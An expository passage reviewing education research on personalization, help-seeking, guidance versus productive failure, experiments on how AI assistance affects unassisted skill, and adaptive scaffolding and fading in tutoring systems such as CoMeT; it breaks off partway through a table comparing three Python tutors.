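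In 2008 Pashler, McDaniel, Rohrer and Bjork reviewed the research on learning styles. They found very few experiments able to test the theory, and several of those contradicted it. Learning & the Brain calls the theory "thoroughly debunked" and argues that the format of a lesson should depend on the material. For example, a lesson on the geography of Spain needs a map, whatever the student's supposed learning style.

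In expertise reversal, the lesson that works better for novices works worse for more knowledgeable learners, a pattern that learning styles lack. But prior knowledge changes with every successful lesson, so a program has to keep measuring it. It is also easy to mistake a temporary stage of learning for a fixed learning style. The apprentices who at first learned best from narrated diagrams would have looked like auditory learners to anyone who tested them only at the start.

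Prior knowledge is not a measure of talent either. *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning* (Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, 2021) combined many studies and found that people who knew more before a lesson also tended to know more after it (correlation 0.534), but that prior knowledge had almost no correlation with how much they gained (−0.059). A label such as "beginner" is therefore useful for predicting where someone will stand relative to others next month, but almost useless for predicting how much she will have learned by then.

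In 2007 Kalyuga complained that developers of adaptive teaching software mostly tailored it to learners' preferences, interests, choices and online history. That fairly describes history-based personalization, which leaves out what the learner knows, even though that is the characteristic with the best evidence behind it.

### Why requests are a poor guide

Learners often ask for help at the wrong time, which is a problem for a program that relies on their requests to keep up with needs that may change within weeks. Aleven and Koedinger found that students frequently didn't ask for a hint even after several errors. In a later study, Aleven and colleagues classified 72% of the student actions they observed as unproductive help-seeking. Some students guess because guessing is quicker than reading a hint, especially on multiple-choice questions, and some may fear the program will mark them down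 for asking.

Other students ask for help too often. EdSurge's *When Asking for Help Hurts Learning* (2015) describes a study of 38 students who used the Geometry Cognitive Tutor. The researchers analysed more than 6,000 steps on which a student had made an error and had a chance to improve. An algorithm, the Help-Seeking Model, classified each action by the student's skill, the time spent and what the student had just done. It classified a request for help as desirable if the step was probably too hard for the student to solve alone, and as "help abuse" if the student clicked for another hint without taking time over the last one.

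The researchers compared each student's behaviour on different steps, so hard-working students could not distort the results by asking for less help. But students may ask for help on the steps they find hardest, and then requests would be associated with poor learning even if the help did no harm. A stronger test is to change how students ask for help and see whether they learn more.

In *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, Roll, Aleven and colleagues tested the Help Tutor, an addition to the Geometry Cognitive Tutor that told students when they were using help badly. For example, it advised students who rushed through hints to slow down. Students' use of help improved, but they didn't learn more geometry. Perhaps the improvement was too small to matter, or perhaps the researchers' model of good help-seeking was partly wrong.

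A program can also offer help before a student asks. Murray and VanLehn found in 2006 that this worked better for some students and could save time. It would suit students who avoid hints but make things worse for those who already rely on them.

A user's past requests are therefore a doubtful basis for a user model. If the Python learner rarely asks for help in June, she may have become skilled, or she may be copying old scripts that she doesn't understand.

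### Guidance first or struggle first

Lee and Anderson (2013), in *Student Learning*, describe the dispute over how much guidance learners need as "seemingly unending". On one side, Kirschner et al. (2006) criticize teaching that expects students to construct their own solutions to realistic problems, and they reject its assumptions that people learn best this way and that guidance interferes with learning. Cognitive load theory supports their view for beginners, because searching for a solution uses mental capacity needed for learning.

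The other side holds that some struggle is useful. The psychologist Robert Bjork calls a difficulty desirable if it makes practice harder but improves what people remember or can do later. For example, Buchin and Mulligan (2023), in *Retrieval-Based Learning and Prior Knowledge*, note that testing yourself on a text typically helps later memory more than rereading it, although researchers have paid little attention to whether the benefit depends on what people already know. A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it, and a beginner who can't recall anything gets no practice at recalling.

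Productive failure, an approach developed by Manu Kapur, goes further by having students try to solve a problem before being taught the method. The teacher explains it afterwards. Most students fail, but the attempt is supposed to show them what they don't know and prepare them for the explanation. Supporters expect it to help mainly with understanding the idea and applying it to new problems. Since students still get a full explanation, supporters and the guidance-first side disagree mostly about whether it should come before or after the attempt.

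Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2019) tested the order of explanation and problem solving in two randomized experiments, in which Year 5 pupils learned about the energy efficiency of lights. In the first, 64 pupils took part, and those who had the explanation first did better on problems like the ones in the lesson, but no better on unfamiliar problems. In the second, 71 pupils studied material with more parts to keep in mind at once, and those who had the explanation first again did better. These results count against productive failure for young beginners with complicated material. They are weaker evidence about adults who already know something of the subject, and they come from a single topic and from researchers who helped to develop cognitive load theory.

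What happens after a failure also affects how much people learn. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) looks at lessons in which students study solutions that contain mistakes. Students learned more when the lesson explained the errors or prompted them to explain the errors themselves. An assistant that lets a user struggle with a script first would therefore do better to go through what went wrong afterward than to leave her alone with the broken script.

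Both positions can be right for the Python learner in the same afternoon. She has plotted files many times, so when she plots another, the assistant would probably teach her more by waiting until she has tried. When she opens a machine-learning library for the first time, a complete example with an explanation is likely to be the better start, and the assistant should not withhold one just because she can plot files without help.

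## Whether AI help slows the growth of skill

The tutoring programs in that research mostly checked students' steps or gave hints, but a general chatbot will do the whole exercise if a student asks. Researchers have run many experiments on how such help affects people's unassisted performance, with conflicting results. Distinguishing three outcomes makes these results easier to interpret.

The Python learner might fail to gain a skill, handing in working scripts all spring but still unable to write one herself in June. She might lose a skill she already had, such as merging two files, after months of leaving it to the assistant. Or she might choose not to learn, because she only needs the chart and would rather spend the afternoon on something else. All three could produce the same poor score on a test taken without the assistant. Researchers can show a loss only if they have an earlier measurement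 of the same skill, and they can recognize a choice only if they know what she wanted. Choosing not to learn isn't a harm in itself, though she may regret it if she misjudged the consequences.

### Practice with a chatbot, then a test without one

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and some with no AI. The plain chatbot raised practice grades by 48% and the hint version by 127%. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the plain chatbot got grades 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The hint version largely avoided this loss.

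The guarded version more than doubled practice grades but left students roughly as skilled as they would have been without it. A user model built from practice grades would have badly overestimated the skill of both groups. It would have rated the plain-chatbot students well above those without AI, even though the chatbot users had learned less. The experiment is good evidence of a failure to gain skill, but it doesn't show that anyone lost skill, because the 17% figure compares students with other students rather than with their own earlier results.

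Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a smaller experiment closer to the Python learner's situation. They recruited 52 developers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

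The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the available points (Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%), and was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding bugs, which fits the number of errors developers ran into during the task. The median was three without AI and one with it.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

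| How developers used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Got the code first, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
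| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

These figures imply an average of about 51% for the AI group, and therefore about two thirds for the group without AI. Developers who asked only about concepts did about as well as people with no assistant, in about the same time. The higher score of 86% comes from only two people. The developers also chose how to use the AI, so the scores may partly reflect what kind of programmer asks for an explanation.

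Some participants may have chosen not to learn the Trio library. They received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as possible, and nobody's job depended on knowing Trio, so handing the work to the AI was a sensible choice. Even so, some people in the AI group wrote afterwards that they had felt "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention.

### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tried to measure willingness to persist as well as ability. They ran three randomized online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first two, people worked through fraction problems, some with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three final problems alone. The third used reading questions from practice material for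 the SAT, an American university entrance test.

People could skip any problem. The fraction experiments had no penalty for wrong answers and no extra pay for right ones, so skipping was a fairly clear sign that someone didn't want to try. The table shows results for the last three problems. The share of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting the shares of correct answers and skips.

| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Wrong |
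|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | Had AI earlier | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | Never had AI | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Fractions, second | Had AI earlier | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | Never had AI | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Reading | Had AI earlier | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| | Never had AI | 89% | 1% | 10% |

In all three experiments, skipping accounts for about half of the gap in problems solved. An experimenter who recorded only correct answers would have mistaken that part of the gap for a difference in ability. In the second experiment, however, the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

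The first experiment also exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept weak participants whose assistant had solved the problems for them. The second experiment excluded people based on a short test beforehand, and the gap between the groups fell from 17 points to 6.

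In that experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The groups had scored about equally on a test beforehand, but that test had three easy problems, so it could have missed differences in skill or motivation.

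The experiments are good evidence that briefly using an AI that gives answers makes people less willing to work alone immediately afterwards. They can't show whether the reluctance lasts until the next day. The participants also had little reason to care about fractions, and someone who wants to become an analyst may well react differently when her assistant is unavailable.

### Trials in which AI improved unassisted results

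Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Some could use AI, and the others could use only the web and a short reading. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher.

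A week later, the students with AI access were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations), and graders rated their new essays, written alone, 0.24 standard deviations higher. These later results are less certain, because chance would produce gaps this large about 7 or 8 times in a hundred if AI made no difference. Cheating may also explain part of the immediate gain, because students with AI access broke the rules of the first test more often. Leaving out those who admitted it reduces the immediate gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

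The results probably differ from Shen and Tamkin's because the AI took over a different part of the work. The Middlebury students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, and they were tested on their knowledge of the topic. Having the AI draft part of an essay could leave them more time to learn that material. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study practiced by writing and debugging code, so they got less practice when the assistant did it for them.

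How long students work also matters. Most students at Middlebury used the full 35 minutes, and access to AI made no significant difference to how long they worked. At home, a student who finishes an essay early with AI might stop working. Contractor and Reyes don't conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

They pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), so their own result is not an outlier. Many experiments in this field test tutors with special instructions or restrictions, so the average is weaker evidence about plain chatbots.

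One such tutor is LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. The LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi tested it with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). When a pupil got a mathematics question wrong, the platform offered a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM in which a human tutor checked each message before sending it. The tutors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's messages unchanged or with a tiny edit.

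The best measure of learning was the first question on the next topic, which pupils answered before getting any help. They got it right 66.2% of the time after LearnLM, 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. LearnLM's advantage over hints is well supported, but its advantage over human tutors could be anywhere from slightly negative to 12.4 points. Because people supervised the AI throughout, the trial can't show how well it would teach alone.

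The tutors most often changed LearnLM's messages because of pacing (44.3% of cases). The model tended to keep asking probing questions after a pupil had found the answer. One tutor described children replying, "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing." Even a good tutor can keep helping for too long, and in this study human tutors were present to stop it.

### Whether the way people use AI makes the difference

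Contractor and Reyes also classified how students used the chatbot. Most AI users (61%) had it explain or advise, 9% had it do the work, and 27% did both. Students who had it do the work handed in essays rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when they wrote alone, their essays were rated slightly below the other group's. This reversal rests on perhaps half a dozen students, who chose to use AI that way rather than being assigned to.

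*Beyond Access* (2026) shows the same difficulty in a university statistics course. Students who used a language model in a guided way scored 16 points higher on a quiz taken without help than those who used it without restriction, although the unrestricted group had the highest average in the last practice session. But the researchers grouped students by how they actually used the model, and the 16-point difference could be due to chance.

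Experiments that assign people to different ways of using the same AI are more convincing. Contractor and Reyes found six, including Bastani and colleagues' comparison of the two chatbots. In four of them, steering learners towards hints, explanations or their own notes raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the fifth, students learned no more from a tutor with built-in support than from ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't improve their exam results. Similarly, the Help Tutor improved students' use of hints without teaching them more geometry.

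Together, these studies are fairly strong evidence that the kind of help matters, but weaker evidence that learners can protect themselves by resolving to use AI well, because the successful experiments mostly changed the tool or the task.

### Eight years of programming practice

Learning to program well takes far longer than most of these experiments lasted. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) uses the records of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website where users practise programming problems and compete for a rating. The records run from 2018 to 2025, before and after the release of ChatGPT.

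The records don't show who used AI, so Yao inferred it from how people practised. Someone who pastes in AI-written solutions should solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts per solved problem, and make fewer quick corrections after a failure. Yao combined these three signs into a score.

Among 5,283 users who had not reached the finals of two elite contests, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, which is about 6% of the average gain for all users (about 300 points). Among 1,407 users who had reached those finals, where organizers ban AI and watch contestants in person, the association was weaker and not statistically significant.

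The sign reversed for finalists who had started competing after AI coding tools appeared and had reached the university contest, the ICPC. In this group, a larger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with slightly better team results at the finals, by about 0.16 problems on an average of 4.8. Yao attributes this to the qualifying rounds, which remove people who use AI in place of practising and keep those who use it to practise better.

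That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for AI as the cause is weak. The change in practice habits doesn't closely match the timing of either GitHub Copilot's or ChatGPT's release. It was largest on fairly hard problems and absent on the easiest ones, where AI should have been most useful. A person who thinks longer before submitting would produce the same data. Codeforces ratings also come from unsupervised contests, so they may partly measure how well people use AI while competing. The ICPC result avoids that problem, but only 67 of its contestants had started in the AI period.

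Yao's results raise a problem for any system that infers skill from a practice record. If Yao is right, the same record can come from someone whose skill is growing quickly or from someone who has stopped practising.

### Losing a skill already held

The studies so far offer little evidence of loss. The closest comes from the second experiment by Liu and colleagues. People who had mainly used AI to get answers had a solve rate 11 percentage points lower on the last problems than on the easy ones they had done beforehand, while the rate for people without AI barely changed. But the first group's skip rate also rose by 11 points, so they may have become less willing to try rather than less able. The evidence usually given for loss comes from medicine. Yao cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.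 After the doctors began using AI that helps spot adenomas, their detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

This study includes an earlier measurement, which is needed to show a loss of skill, and the skill matters. But it was observational, and comparing two periods can't separate the effect of AI from other changes. The later patients may have had fewer growths to find, or the doctors may have been busier. Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may still have been able to spot growths as well as before but looked less carefully without an alert to rely on. That would call for a different remedy from retraining them to spot growths.

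Yao also reviews other workplace studies, whose results are more mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied call-centre workers who had an AI assistant. When it broke down, the workers still handled chats faster than they had before they used it, so they had apparently learned something from it.

Autor and colleagues ran a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain, but their work was more often either poor or good. AI may have helped some juniors learn while taking the place of learning for others, and an average of zero wouldn't show either effect. The Python learner is closer to the juniors, so she couldn't tell from the average alone which effect to expect.

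### What this says about personalization

Almost all of these experiments compare AI with no AI, or one fixed form of help with another. Bastani and colleagues' two chatbots had different instructions but the same information about each student. Shen and Tamkin gave everyone in the AI group the same assistant, as did Liu and colleagues. Contractor and Reyes provided ready-made ChatGPT accounts, so most of their students used a chatbot with no record of them. LearnLM received the pupil's wrong answer but no information about past sessions, and one tutor remarked that it couldn't greet a pupil it had already helped twice.

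These studies are therefore evidence about AI help, and they would apply equally to an assistant with no memory. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on tutoring with language models, found a similar gap. Studies often judge the quality of the teaching, but far fewer test whether adapting it to the learner helps, and evidence on what learners remember later is especially limited.

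*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, is one large exception. It describes a five-month Python course for high-school students in Taipei. All the students had the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until they had made an effort. Half got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, the program chose the difficulty of each problem based on a record of the student's work. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn*, the order of problems was the only difference between the groups.

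The program's user model assumes the learner will change. For each topic, the program estimates how well a student performs at the start, how well she could eventually perform, and how quickly she improves. After each problem it revises these estimates, using the number of serious attempts she made and the quality of her conversation with the chatbot. It then simulates several sequences of problems, picks the one that should lead to the best performance, and gives her the first problem in it.

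On a final exam without AI, the students with personalized sequences scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants, after exclusions for dropping out, cheating and other reasons. These exclusions could distort the result, but Chung and colleagues found no significant difference in attrition between the groups.

This is the best evidence here that personalization can speed up learning. It is also consistent with the poor result for history-based recommendations in the prayer app. That system followed what similar learners had preferred, while this one tracked what each student could do. Students new to Python gained more, while those with experience did just as well with the fixed order, according to The Hechinger Report. The students were volunteers, and many were highly motivated.

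But the experiment tailored the problems, not the amount of help the chatbot gave. It also compared an up-to-date user model with none, so it can't show how much harm an outdated one would do.

A smaller experiment did vary whether the AI's help was personalized, and its results were worse. In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 46 people read two articles with opposing views and write an argumentative essay with AI suggestions. One group got suggestions based only on the passages each person had highlighted while reading, and the other got suggestions based on the full articles.

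| | Suggestions from own highlights | Suggestions from full articles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the articles highlighted | 45% | 5% |
| Reading time | 9.5 min | 6.5 min |
| Share of the essay left as the AI wrote it | 92% | 71% |
| Number of edits | 588 | 1,847 |
| Sense of ownership, from 1 to 7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

People who got personalized suggestions read for longer but wrote less of the essay themselves and felt less like its authors. Qin and colleagues think that people had come to highlight text to give the AI input instead of to understand what they were reading. The personalization therefore changed the behaviour it was supposed to learn from, and it would have been a mistake for a system to treat those highlights as a sign of what interested the reader.

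But participants knew that the AI could use only what they highlighted, so marking half the article was a reasonable response to the rules. An assistant that draws on last year's conversations doesn't require users to highlight anything. The record was also only minutes old, too recent to be out of date. The experiment shows that personalization can increase reliance on AI, which could slow learning, but Qin and colleagues didn't measure learning, and nobody took a test without help afterwards.

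The last step of the argument for lock-in remains untested. Good evidence shows that the help people are offered changes what they practise, and Bastani and colleagues' results show that a record of assisted work can be badly misleading. But none of these researchers gave one group an assistant that relied on an old record and another group an assistant that updated as they changed, then compared what the two groups could do alone months later.

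## Scaffolding and fading: how support is reduced

Researchers have studied for fifty years how to reduce help during a lesson as the learner improves, which is a smaller version of the problem of keeping up with a changing user. They call this temporary support scaffolding, because builders take scaffolding down once a wall can stand without it.

The first long discussion of scaffolding was *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976). It described a single tutor teaching children a complex construction task, as Hendrick points out in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*. The tutor handled the parts that were beyond a child so that the child could concentrate on the rest. *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* lists six things such a tutor does. She gets the child interested, simplifies the task, keeps the child working towards the goal, points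 out where an attempt differs from a good solution, keeps frustration under control, and demonstrates. Most chatbots are good at demonstrating, but a chatbot that only supplies a finished script does none of the other five things.

### Three properties of scaffolding

A review of a decade of research, *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010), names three properties that define scaffolding.

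Contingent support depends on what the learner has just shown she can do. If the Python learner mistypes a column name, a contingent tutor helps with that and leaves the rest of the script to her. Fading means reducing support over time. LearnLab's examples include leaving blanks where a program used to show worked steps, testing a fact instead of presenting it, delaying feedback, and lengthening the gap between practice sessions.

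The third property, transfer of responsibility, means that the learner takes over the tutor's job. Fading doesn't guarantee this. A program could stop giving hints but still choose every exercise and check every line, leaving the learner no practice at deciding what to do next or noticing her own mistakes.

Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026) complain in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* that educational software described as "scaffolding" has often lost these properties. Teachers also find them hard to provide. Van de Pol, Volman and Beishuizen observed three social studies teachers at innovative schools for *Patterns of contingent teaching in teacher-student interaction* and saw little contingent teaching.

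The usual rule for contingent support is the contingent shift rule: give more help after the learner fails and less after she succeeds. If s is the level of help, from 1 for a general prompt to 5 for a full demonstration, a simple version is:

- after a failure, s rises by 1, up to 5
- after a success, s falls by 1, down to 1

The rule uses only the learner's last attempt and current level, so it needs no long record of her. It also can't leave her at the wrong level for long, as long as the tutor can tell success from failure. Hendrick describes a 1978 experiment by David Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton that tested the rule and became the standard evidence for it. Hendrick adds that few people questioned its foundations until recently.

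### Fixed and adaptive fading on a four-step problem

Most experiments on fading use worked examples, which are problems with the solution written out. Suppose a Python exercise has four steps: load a file, clean the data, calculate monthly averages, and plot them. The learner first sees all four steps worked out. In backward fading, she then does the last step herself, then the last two, and so on until she does all four.

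With fixed fading, the number of steps a learner must solve herself depends only on how many exercises she has seen, while with adaptive fading it depends on her results. One adaptive rule gives her one more step to solve whenever she gets all her steps right. If she gets a step wrong, the next exercise shows everything up to and including that step and leaves the rest to her.

Suppose she can calculate averages only after seeing that step worked out three times. For simplicity, suppose also that she learns nothing from failed attempts.

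| Exercise | Her steps, fixed fading | Result | Her steps, adaptive fading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | | None | |
| 2 | Plot | Right | Plot | Right |
| 3 | Average, plot | Average wrong | Average, plot | Average wrong |
| 4 | Clean, average, plot | Average wrong | Plot | Right |
| 5 | All four | Average wrong | Average, plot | Right |
| 6 | All four | Average wrong | Clean, average, plot | Right |
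| 7 | All four | Average wrong | All four | Right |

The fixed schedule shows her the averages only twice. The adaptive schedule gives her the third demonstration in exercise 4, and she is working alone by exercise 7. A learner who needs only one demonstration gets the same support under both schedules and does all four steps from exercise 5 onwards.

A slower fixed schedule would also have worked for this learner. If it removed one step every two exercises, she would have seen the averages four times before having to calculate them. But the quick learner would have sat through unnecessary demonstrations. A fixed schedule relies on a guess, made in advance, that everyone improves at the same speed, though this is less extreme than assuming that nobody improves.

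### Testing adaptive fading on electrical circuits

The adaptive rule in the example comes from Reisslein, Reisslein and Seeling (2006), who tested it on 65 first-year students at an American high school. The students, who were about 14 and knew nothing about the subject, learned to calculate the total resistance of a parallel circuit in three steps. They had up to eight problems and 20 minutes of practice. Half of them had to solve one more step themselves every two problems. For the other half, the program followed the adaptive rule.

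Immediately afterwards, everyone took a paper test without help. On problems like those they had practised, the adaptive group averaged 95% and the fixed group 87%, a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations. On problems that required the same principles in a different order, the adaptive group averaged 20% and the fixed group 7%, a difference of about 0.80 standard deviations. So adaptive fading helped with unfamiliar problems too, although both groups got most of those wrong.

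Students with lower school grades gained most on the familiar problems, scoring 95% with adaptive fading and 77% with the fixed schedule. Students with higher grades scored about 95% either way, but the test was too easy to show whether they had gained anything.

Extra practice is unlikely to explain the adaptive group's results, since its members attempted about 12 steps each, compared with 11 in the fixed group, and spent nearly two minutes less on practice. Reisslein and colleagues conclude that students benefited from getting a demonstration or a new challenge when they needed it. That is probably right, but the adaptive rule could also fade support twice as fast. A student who made no mistakes was solving whole problems by the fourth problem, whereas everyone on the fixed schedule waited until the seventh. An experiment could separate speed from responsiveness by giving each student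 in a third group the exact sequence that a student in the adaptive group had received. The original experiment also ended on the day it began, so it measured unassisted performance but not whether the skill lasted.

### Testing adaptive fading in geometry

Ron Salden and colleagues ran two experiments with a longer delay before the final test, one in a laboratory and one in a school. Both compared three versions of the Geometry Cognitive Tutor. In the first, students solved every problem themselves, with the tutor's usual hints and feedback. The second began with worked examples and faded them on a fixed schedule, and the third faded them according to each student's progress.

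*Measuring Learning Progress via Self-Explanations versus Problem Solving* (Otieno, Schwonke and colleagues, 2011) describes the laboratory experiment, in which 57 German students, 19 for each version, worked through 15 problems in a session of about 90 minutes. They took a paper test immediately afterwards and the same test a week later. The adaptive group did better than the other two groups combined, by 0.49 standard deviations on the first test and 0.59 on the second.

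These gains are useful, and because they lasted a week they are more convincing than results from an immediate test alone. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. The main comparison pools the fixed-fading group with the group that had no examples, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of adaptive over fixed fading. The immediate difference Otieno and colleagues report is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that adaptive fading can't be worse.

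*Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?* (Renkl, Schwonke and colleagues), the project's own record, describes the classroom experiment, in which 51 tenth-grade students in rural Pennsylvania used the tutor for about five hours. On the delayed test, students with adaptive fading scored 0.96 standard deviations higher than those who had solved every problem themselves. The effect is large, but the comparison appears to cover only 22 students, and the record lists no significant advantage of adaptive over fixed fading.

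How the tutor measured progress in these experiments matters for any system that both helps a person and tries to measure her. At the start, the worked examples supplied the answers, so the tutor measured a student's progress by having her explain them. If an example gave an angle as 30 degrees, she had to name the geometric rule that made it so. The tutor then reduced its help according to how well she explained the answers.

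Otieno and colleagues found that the number of wrong reasons students gave during practice predicted their later test scores better than the number of wrong answers did. Students who gave more wrong reasons did worse on every later test, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.65. For wrong answers, the correlations were between −0.12 and −0.34, and only one was clearly different from zero. This may be partly because every student gave a reason for every step, while those with worked examples had fewer answers to get wrong. Still, an assistant that writes a script for the Python learner could learn something about her by asking her why the script drops the empty rows before averaging.

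### Studies in which fading added little

Other experiments are less encouraging about fixed fading. Renkl and colleagues report four laboratory studies, each with 30 to 62 students, that compared faded examples with ordinary problem solving in the same tutor. Only one found a gain in learning, which was limited to understanding of concepts. Two found that students given examples finished sooner. *Accounting for Beneficial Effects of Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving* similarly concludes from eight studies that adding examples to Cognitive Tutors mainly saved time.

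Fixed fading also did no better than simpler methods in Reisslein and colleagues' study of 185 engineering students, the same study that found an expertise reversal. On unfamiliar problems, beginners with faded examples scored 3.7 out of 12, compared with 5.6 for beginners who alternated between a full example and a full problem. The differences between the teaching methods were not statistically significant overall, but they were unfavorable to fading. Reisslein and colleagues suspect that the program faded too quickly for beginners. It showed them only one complete example of each kind of circuit before it started removing steps.

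The broadest challenge comes from a 2017 meta-analysis by Belland and colleagues, which combined 144 experiments on computer-based scaffolding in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Scaffolding raised learning by 0.46 standard deviations on average, but the benefit was about the same whether or not the support changed over time, and regardless of the rule for changing it. Some researchers would say that support that never fades isn't scaffolding, and the handbook chapter *Scaffolding* lists this as an open debate in the field. The meta-analysis suggests that unchanging support can help people learn a good deal, whether or not it counts as scaffolding.

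Contingent support doesn't always help either. According to Hou and colleagues, 2015 classroom research by van de Pol, Volman and colleagues found that highly contingent support improved achievement only when help was infrequent. The gain also depended on taking students' effort into account. Students appreciated contingent support more, but that doesn't show they learned more from it.

These results can be reconciled. Fixed fading moves too fast for some learners and too slowly for others, so its average effect may be close to zero even if the right pace would help everyone. Adaptive fading can fix this only when a program can detect success, which is easy when the task is to calculate a circuit's resistance and hard in the open-ended projects that Belland and colleagues covered. If the program assesses the learner incorrectly, adaptive fading may work no better than a fixed schedule.

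The finding about infrequent help may simply reflect that students need time to use advice. A teacher who returns every minute leaves them little time, even if the advice is perfectly adjusted. An assistant that comments on every line the Python learner types could do the same.

The meta-analysis also compares results across different studies. Programs with fading may have had harder subjects, different learners or stricter tests than programs without it, which could hide a real benefit. Reisslein and colleagues randomly assigned students to the two kinds of fading, so their experiment is better evidence on adaptive fading, but only for 65 teenagers and one type of circuit. Adaptive fading seems able to beat a fixed schedule when a task has clear steps and checkable answers. There is much less reason to expect that programs with fading will generally teach more than programs without it.

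### CoMeT's ladder of support

Success is harder for a chatbot to detect than for a circuit tutor, because the chatbot's user can write anything or not reply at all. Hou and colleagues built a programming tutor called CoMeT to address this problem. The learner has a chat window, a sketchpad for plans and a code editor, which stays locked until she submits a plan.

CoMeT separates the work a tutor does from the decisions it leaves to the learner. The tutor may write a whole program for her, but first it asks her to make the decisions the program depends on. In a task about bus fares, for example, she has to decide whether exactly nine o'clock counts as peak time. The researchers listed these decisions in advance for each task.

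For each unsettled decision, the tutor has a ladder of three kinds of help:

1. It names the decision and points to where the answer can be found.
2. It asks again, with a specific hint that narrows the question.
3. It works through a smaller problem with the same structure and asks her to apply the idea to her own.

If none of these works, the tutor makes that one decision, explains its choice and moves on. If r is the current rung, the update rule is:

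- r returns to 1 if the learner makes use of the last help
- r rises by 1 if the tutor gave help and she didn't use it
- r stays the same otherwise, for example when she asks a simple factual question

Suppose the learner asks for the whole bus-fare program. The tutor asks how to treat nine o'clock, and she tells it to just write the code. It gives a hint, and she repeats her request. It might then describe a café with a discount "before nine" and a customer who walks in at exactly nine. If she now says that nine o'clock should be peak, the tutor accepts this and asks about the next decision, starting again from the first rung. Asking for code instead of a hint doesn't reset the count, because both kinds of request count towards the same three rounds.

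This is a more abrupt version of the contingent shift rule, since one success drops the help to its lowest level instead of reducing it by one. It guards against helping for too long, but a struggling learner may have to work back up through every level of help for each decision.

CoMeT judges whether she used the help by first checking her message and work against patterns the researchers wrote. If this check is inconclusive, a language model gives a one-word verdict. If that is also unclear, CoMeT counts a sufficiently long message as success.

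### Three tutors compared

Hou and colleagues had 131 adults, nearly all aged 18 to 26, complete three short Python tasks, each with a different tutor. About a fifth had never used Python. One tutor answered every question and wrote code on request, one only asked questions, and the third used the ladder. All three ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers balanced the order of the tutors across participants.

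| | Answers on request | Only asks questions | Uses the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort spent on the approach, from 1 to 5 | 2.95 | 3.27 | 3.28 |
| Frustration, from 1 to 5 | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Messages from the learner per session | 5.0 | 14.0 | 16.8 |
| Sessions in which the learner asked it to build something | 51.1% | 23.7% | 50.4% |
| Complete programs it wrote in the chat, per session | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
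| Sessions counted as giving away the full answer | 59.5% | 16.0% | 6.1% |

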